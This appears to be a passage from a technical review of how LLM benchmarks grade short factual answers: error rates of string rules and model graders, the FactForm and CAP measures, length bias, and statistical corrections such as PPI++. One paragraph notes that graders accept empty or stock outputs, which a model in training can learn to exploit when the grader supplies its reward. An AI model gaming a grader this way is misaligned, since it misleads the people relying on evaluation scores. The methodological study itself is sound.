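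The third grade also makes a single score harder to interpret. On the new benchmark, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. But it attempted only 35.5% of the questions, so its F-score was 28.3, compared with Gemini's 55.6.

Other papers keep the three grades, but some change the conditions for each grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) applies the original wording to the open version of Natural Questions, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. Under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an answer is incorrect if it "adds a false claim". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any prediction that "matches, implies or covers" the gold answer, and has the grader ignore explanations. An answer that correctly names Paris but gets its population wrong fails under the *Cortex* prompt and passes under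 the *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* prompt. Two scores from "SimpleQA-style grading" may therefore not be comparable.

### Error rates of rules and graders

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares nine ways of scoring short factual answers, using 998 answers from EVOUNA. People checked the facts in 400 of them and found 384 clearly correct or incorrect. The model graders ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the table, the second column shows the average credit that correct answers lost, and the third shows the average credit that wrong answers received.

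| Scoring method | Lost on correct answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Containment match | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM, a small trained matcher | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Model grader, yes or no | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The yes-or-no grader did better than containment on both counts. Its remaining losses came largely from the gold answers. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually right, because the gold lists are incomplete or out of date. A matcher that relies strictly on such a list will reject those answers.

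FactForm is the researchers' own attempt to fix this. It works as follows:

1. A model writes search queries from the question alone, retrieves Wikipedia passages and summarises the relevant facts in a note. The answer plays no part in the search, so it can't steer the evidence.
2. The grader fills in a form with fixed options, including whether the answer matches a gold answer and whether the note supports it.
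3. A program turns the form into a score. A match with a gold answer gets full credit. If there is no match, the note decides, and if the note is silent, the program uses partial scores and the grader's own knowledge.

FactForm improves grading only under some conditions. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the plain yes-or-no grader had a lower balanced error (the average of the two error rates) than FactForm, 19.2% against 24.4%. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer. It is more worth considering when the gold answers are old than when they are complete.

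Graders can also fail to give a verdict. When Feng and colleagues tested earlier graders, between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so dropping them would remove mostly correct answers. How often graders decline to score depends on the prompt. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers under the ordinary grading prompts and 0.1% under FactForm.

Mathematics checkers show the same trade-off. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model gave all ten numbers in the gold answer but put them in two boxes of five. Two of three rule-based scripts rejected the answer, while the model o3 accepted it. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them and a trained model accepted 78.7%. Misses were most common on lists and text. The sample included only answers Gemini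 had accepted, so it can't be used to measure false positives.

Grading errors can be common when a model is the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model, trained to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Some graders even accept outputs that contain no answer. When the output was only a single symbol or a stock opening to a line of reasoning, false-positive rates averaged 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Such outputs are rare in ordinary benchmarks, but a model in training can learn to produce them if the grader supplies its reward.

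One compromise is to apply the string rule first and send only the rejected answers to a model, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) does. This saves money and can recover false negatives, but it can't remove false positives that the string rule accepted. It therefore suits exact match much better than containment.

### What length does to a grader

Hu and colleagues attribute judges' preference for longer replies mainly to the extra information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested that explanation with 50 pairs of replies in which the longer one added elaboration but no new facts. Three judge models still preferred the longer reply, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. But content also affected their choices. When the researchers cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, the judges preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time.

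A matcher has less room for this bias because it compares one output with a gold answer instead of choosing the better of two replies. Details that the gold answer doesn't mention are harder to handle. The matcher can ignore them, which is simple, or try to check them, which requires knowledge beyond the gold answer.

### Eight classes of answer

Yotkova and colleagues built a test of whether automatic measures can tell good additions from bad ones. They sort answers into eight classes, illustrated here with the instruction "Name three cities in Europe":

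| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same three cities as the gold answer |
| Equivalent | The same cities in different words |
| Alternative correct | Three other European cities |
| Correct with valid additions | Three cities and their true locations |
| Partial | Two cities |
| Correct with false additions | The right cities plus one outside Europe |
| Invalid | A wrong answer of some other kind |
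| Contradictory | A denial of the gold answer or of the question's premise |

The first three classes rank equally, and the others follow in order. The dataset has 8,827 answers to questions from three sets of school and university tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most or all of the answers on request, one class at a time. People relabelled 1,638 of them with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.78).

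The researchers' own measure, CAP, first combines the question with each answer to make a statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris". A small model then estimates whether one statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each direction gets a score of

$$D = P(\text{implies}) + 0.3\,P(\text{neither})$$

and the final score gives most of the weight to the direction from gold answer to output:

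$$\mathrm{CAP} = 0.85\,D(\text{gold} \to \text{output}) + 0.15\,D(\text{output} \to \text{gold})$$

The next table shows how often each measure gave the better answer a higher score, first over all pairs of classes with a strict order and then for valid versus false additions. Guessing would give 50%, and ties count as failures.

| Measure | All ordered pairs | Valid above false additions |
|---|---|---|
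| BLEU | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 55.4% | 27.7% |
| METEOR | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| COMET | 61.1% | 41.6% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 69.5% |

The first three measures count overlapping words and do little better than chance overall. They are misleading on additions, because counting words doesn't check whether the extra words are true. BERTScore and COMET, which use trained models to compare texts, don't solve the problem either.

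The formula shows why even CAP only weakly separates valid additions from false ones (the paper reports its 69.5% as an AUC of 69.48). Suppose a model answers "Paris, on the Seine". The gold statement doesn't imply the part about the river, but the output implies the gold statement, so the score is about $0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.405$. "Paris, on the Danube" gets the same score unless the small model happens to encode where the rivers are. Real answers from GPT-4o averaged 0.40 with valid additions and 0.37 with false ones.

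An incomplete answer reverses the pattern because the gold statement implies it, giving it a score of about $0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.895$. CAP therefore ranked valid additions above partial answers only 16% of the time, and using it as a training reward would teach a model to leave things out. The researchers didn't test a large model grader on the dataset, so it is unknown how well current graders would separate the two kinds of addition.

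### A correct name followed by a false claim

Whether such an answer is correct depends on what the benchmark is for. If it tests whether a model can name the capital of France, a mistake about the river is irrelevant, and counting it would penalize the model for adding more than the question asked for. The mistake does matter if the score is meant to show how far a user can trust the whole reply.

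A strict policy also makes the score depend on length again. If 5% of a model's extra claims are false, independently of each other, a correct answer with one extra claim is still marked correct 95% of the time, and one with ten about 60% of the time. A terse model with equally unreliable knowledge would lose nothing. The false claims are real errors, unlike the false negatives of exact match, but they concern things that the question didn't ask and that the terse model wasn't tested on.

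A false statement about the thing asked makes an answer wrong, unlike a false statement about something else. "Malia, Sasha and Susan" is a wrong answer to a question about Barack Obama's children, although it contains both right names. FactForm makes roughly this distinction by cutting an answer's score to a quarter if it contains a false statement about the thing asked. The most informative solution is to report both the share of questions answered correctly and the share of those correct answers that contain a false addition.

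The choice may matter little when questions are easy and models are told to be brief. When Yotkova and colleagues asked three models for concise answers to about 1,000 questions each, people found valid additions in 552 answers and false ones in only 29. The rate of false additions ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4o to 1.6% for Qwen3-8B. Harder questions and longer replies could easily raise these rates.

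### Auditing a string rule

An evaluator doesn't have to replace a cheap string rule to find out how wrong it is. A hand-labelled sample is enough:

1. Draw a random sample of each model's outputs, including the ones the rule accepted.
2. Decide how to treat false additions and partial answers, then have people label each output as correct or incorrect without seeing the model's name or the rule's verdict.
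3. Calculate the rule's sensitivity $s$, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $p$, the share of wrong answers it rejects.
4. Use both to correct the score on the full benchmark.

Sensitivity is the form acceptance rate $c$ and specificity is $1 - f$, so the earlier formula for a score becomes

$$\text{observed} = a\,s + (1-a)(1-p)$$

and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{\text{observed} + p - 1}{s + p - 1}$$

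*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). It works for model graders as well as string rules. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders and show when the raw score is too high or too low. With $s = 0.9$ and $p = 0.7$, the raw score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it.

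Suppose a rule has scored 1,000 outputs from a terse model A and 1,000 from a wordy model B, and people have labelled another 200 from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 58.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers in the sample | 120, of which the rule accepted 114 | 140, of which the rule accepted 84 |
| Wrong answers in the sample | 80, of which the rule rejected 78 | 60, of which the rule rejected 57 |
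| Sensitivity $s$ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specificity $p$ | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.555 / 0.925 = 60% | 0.385 / 0.55 = 70% |

The rule put A ahead by 14.5 points, but B is better by 10.

The hand labels alone give the same two figures, since 120 of 200 is 60% and 140 of 200 is 70%. The formula is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise, by drawing on the 1,000 outputs that nobody labelled. Dividing by $s + p - 1$ also magnifies every sampling error, however, and for B that number is only 0.55. These are the approximate 95% margins of error:

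| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.4 points |
| Correction formula | ±4.4 points | ±12.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 points | ±5.6 points |

The formula helps for A, where the rule is good, but nearly doubles the uncertainty for B, where the rule is poor. PPI++, a newer method, starts from the hand-labelled accuracy and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the rule's scores on the full set and on the sample. When the rule is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate stays close to the hand labels.

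### Why one shared correction fails

Measuring $s$ and $p$ once and using them for every model avoids the tedious work of labelling a sample for each. Lee and colleagues show that this can work if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Exact match does not meet this condition, because its verdict also depends on how much the model writes.

Pooling the samples from A and B gives $s = 0.76$ and $p = 0.96$. The corrected scores are 75% for A and 55% for B, which puts A 20 points ahead even though B is more accurate. This shared correction makes the comparison worse than the raw scores did, and it can never reverse a wrong ranking because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number.

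In EVOUNA, the GPT-3.5 grader's error rates on FiD's short answers imply values of about $s = 0.94$ and $p = 0.93$. Using these values to correct BingChat's observed accuracy of 54.1% leaves it at about 54%, although human graders put it at 78.2%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the problem with two newer graders on MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's answers were 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but both graders judged Qwen's answers much more accurately.

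| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction would have given the wrong model a large lead, and the result would have looked certain because the confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

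Fiedler recommends calculating $s + p - 1$ for each model and checking whether the values differ. Similar values don't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference between the models' values was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing a correction saves much less labeling.

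### What to publish with a score

Readers can't repeat any of these checks from a percentage alone. A report on a short-answer benchmark should include the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text with worked examples, system prompt, chat template, and any verbosity or effort settings |
| Caps | Token limits and stop strings, with the share of each model's outputs that reached them |
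| Patterns | Normalisation and extraction code, in order, with its version and any changes made after seeing outputs |
| Failure rates | Empty, unreadable and refused outputs for each model, and whether they count as wrong |
| Grader | Exact model version and prompt, number of runs, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model with confidence intervals |
| Raw outputs | Complete text before any cutting, with every verdict and hand label |

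If the score is a corrected one, the report should also name the method and state whether the models shared a correction.

An evaluator needs hand-labelled answers to learn how often a grader is right, and measures of the grader's consistency can't replace them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that some standard reliability statistics, calculated from verdicts alone, describe the set of questions and not the grader. To learn whether a grader's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, the evaluator has to vary that wording.

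The version of a commercial grader matters because its provider can change the model without notice. Feng and colleagues recorded the identifier returned with every DeepSeek response and confirmed that it stayed the same throughout their main test.

Raw outputs are the most valuable item on the list because they let others rescore the benchmark. Chandak and colleagues released the model outputs with the human annotations, so other researchers can test a new grader on the same answers and dispute individual labels.
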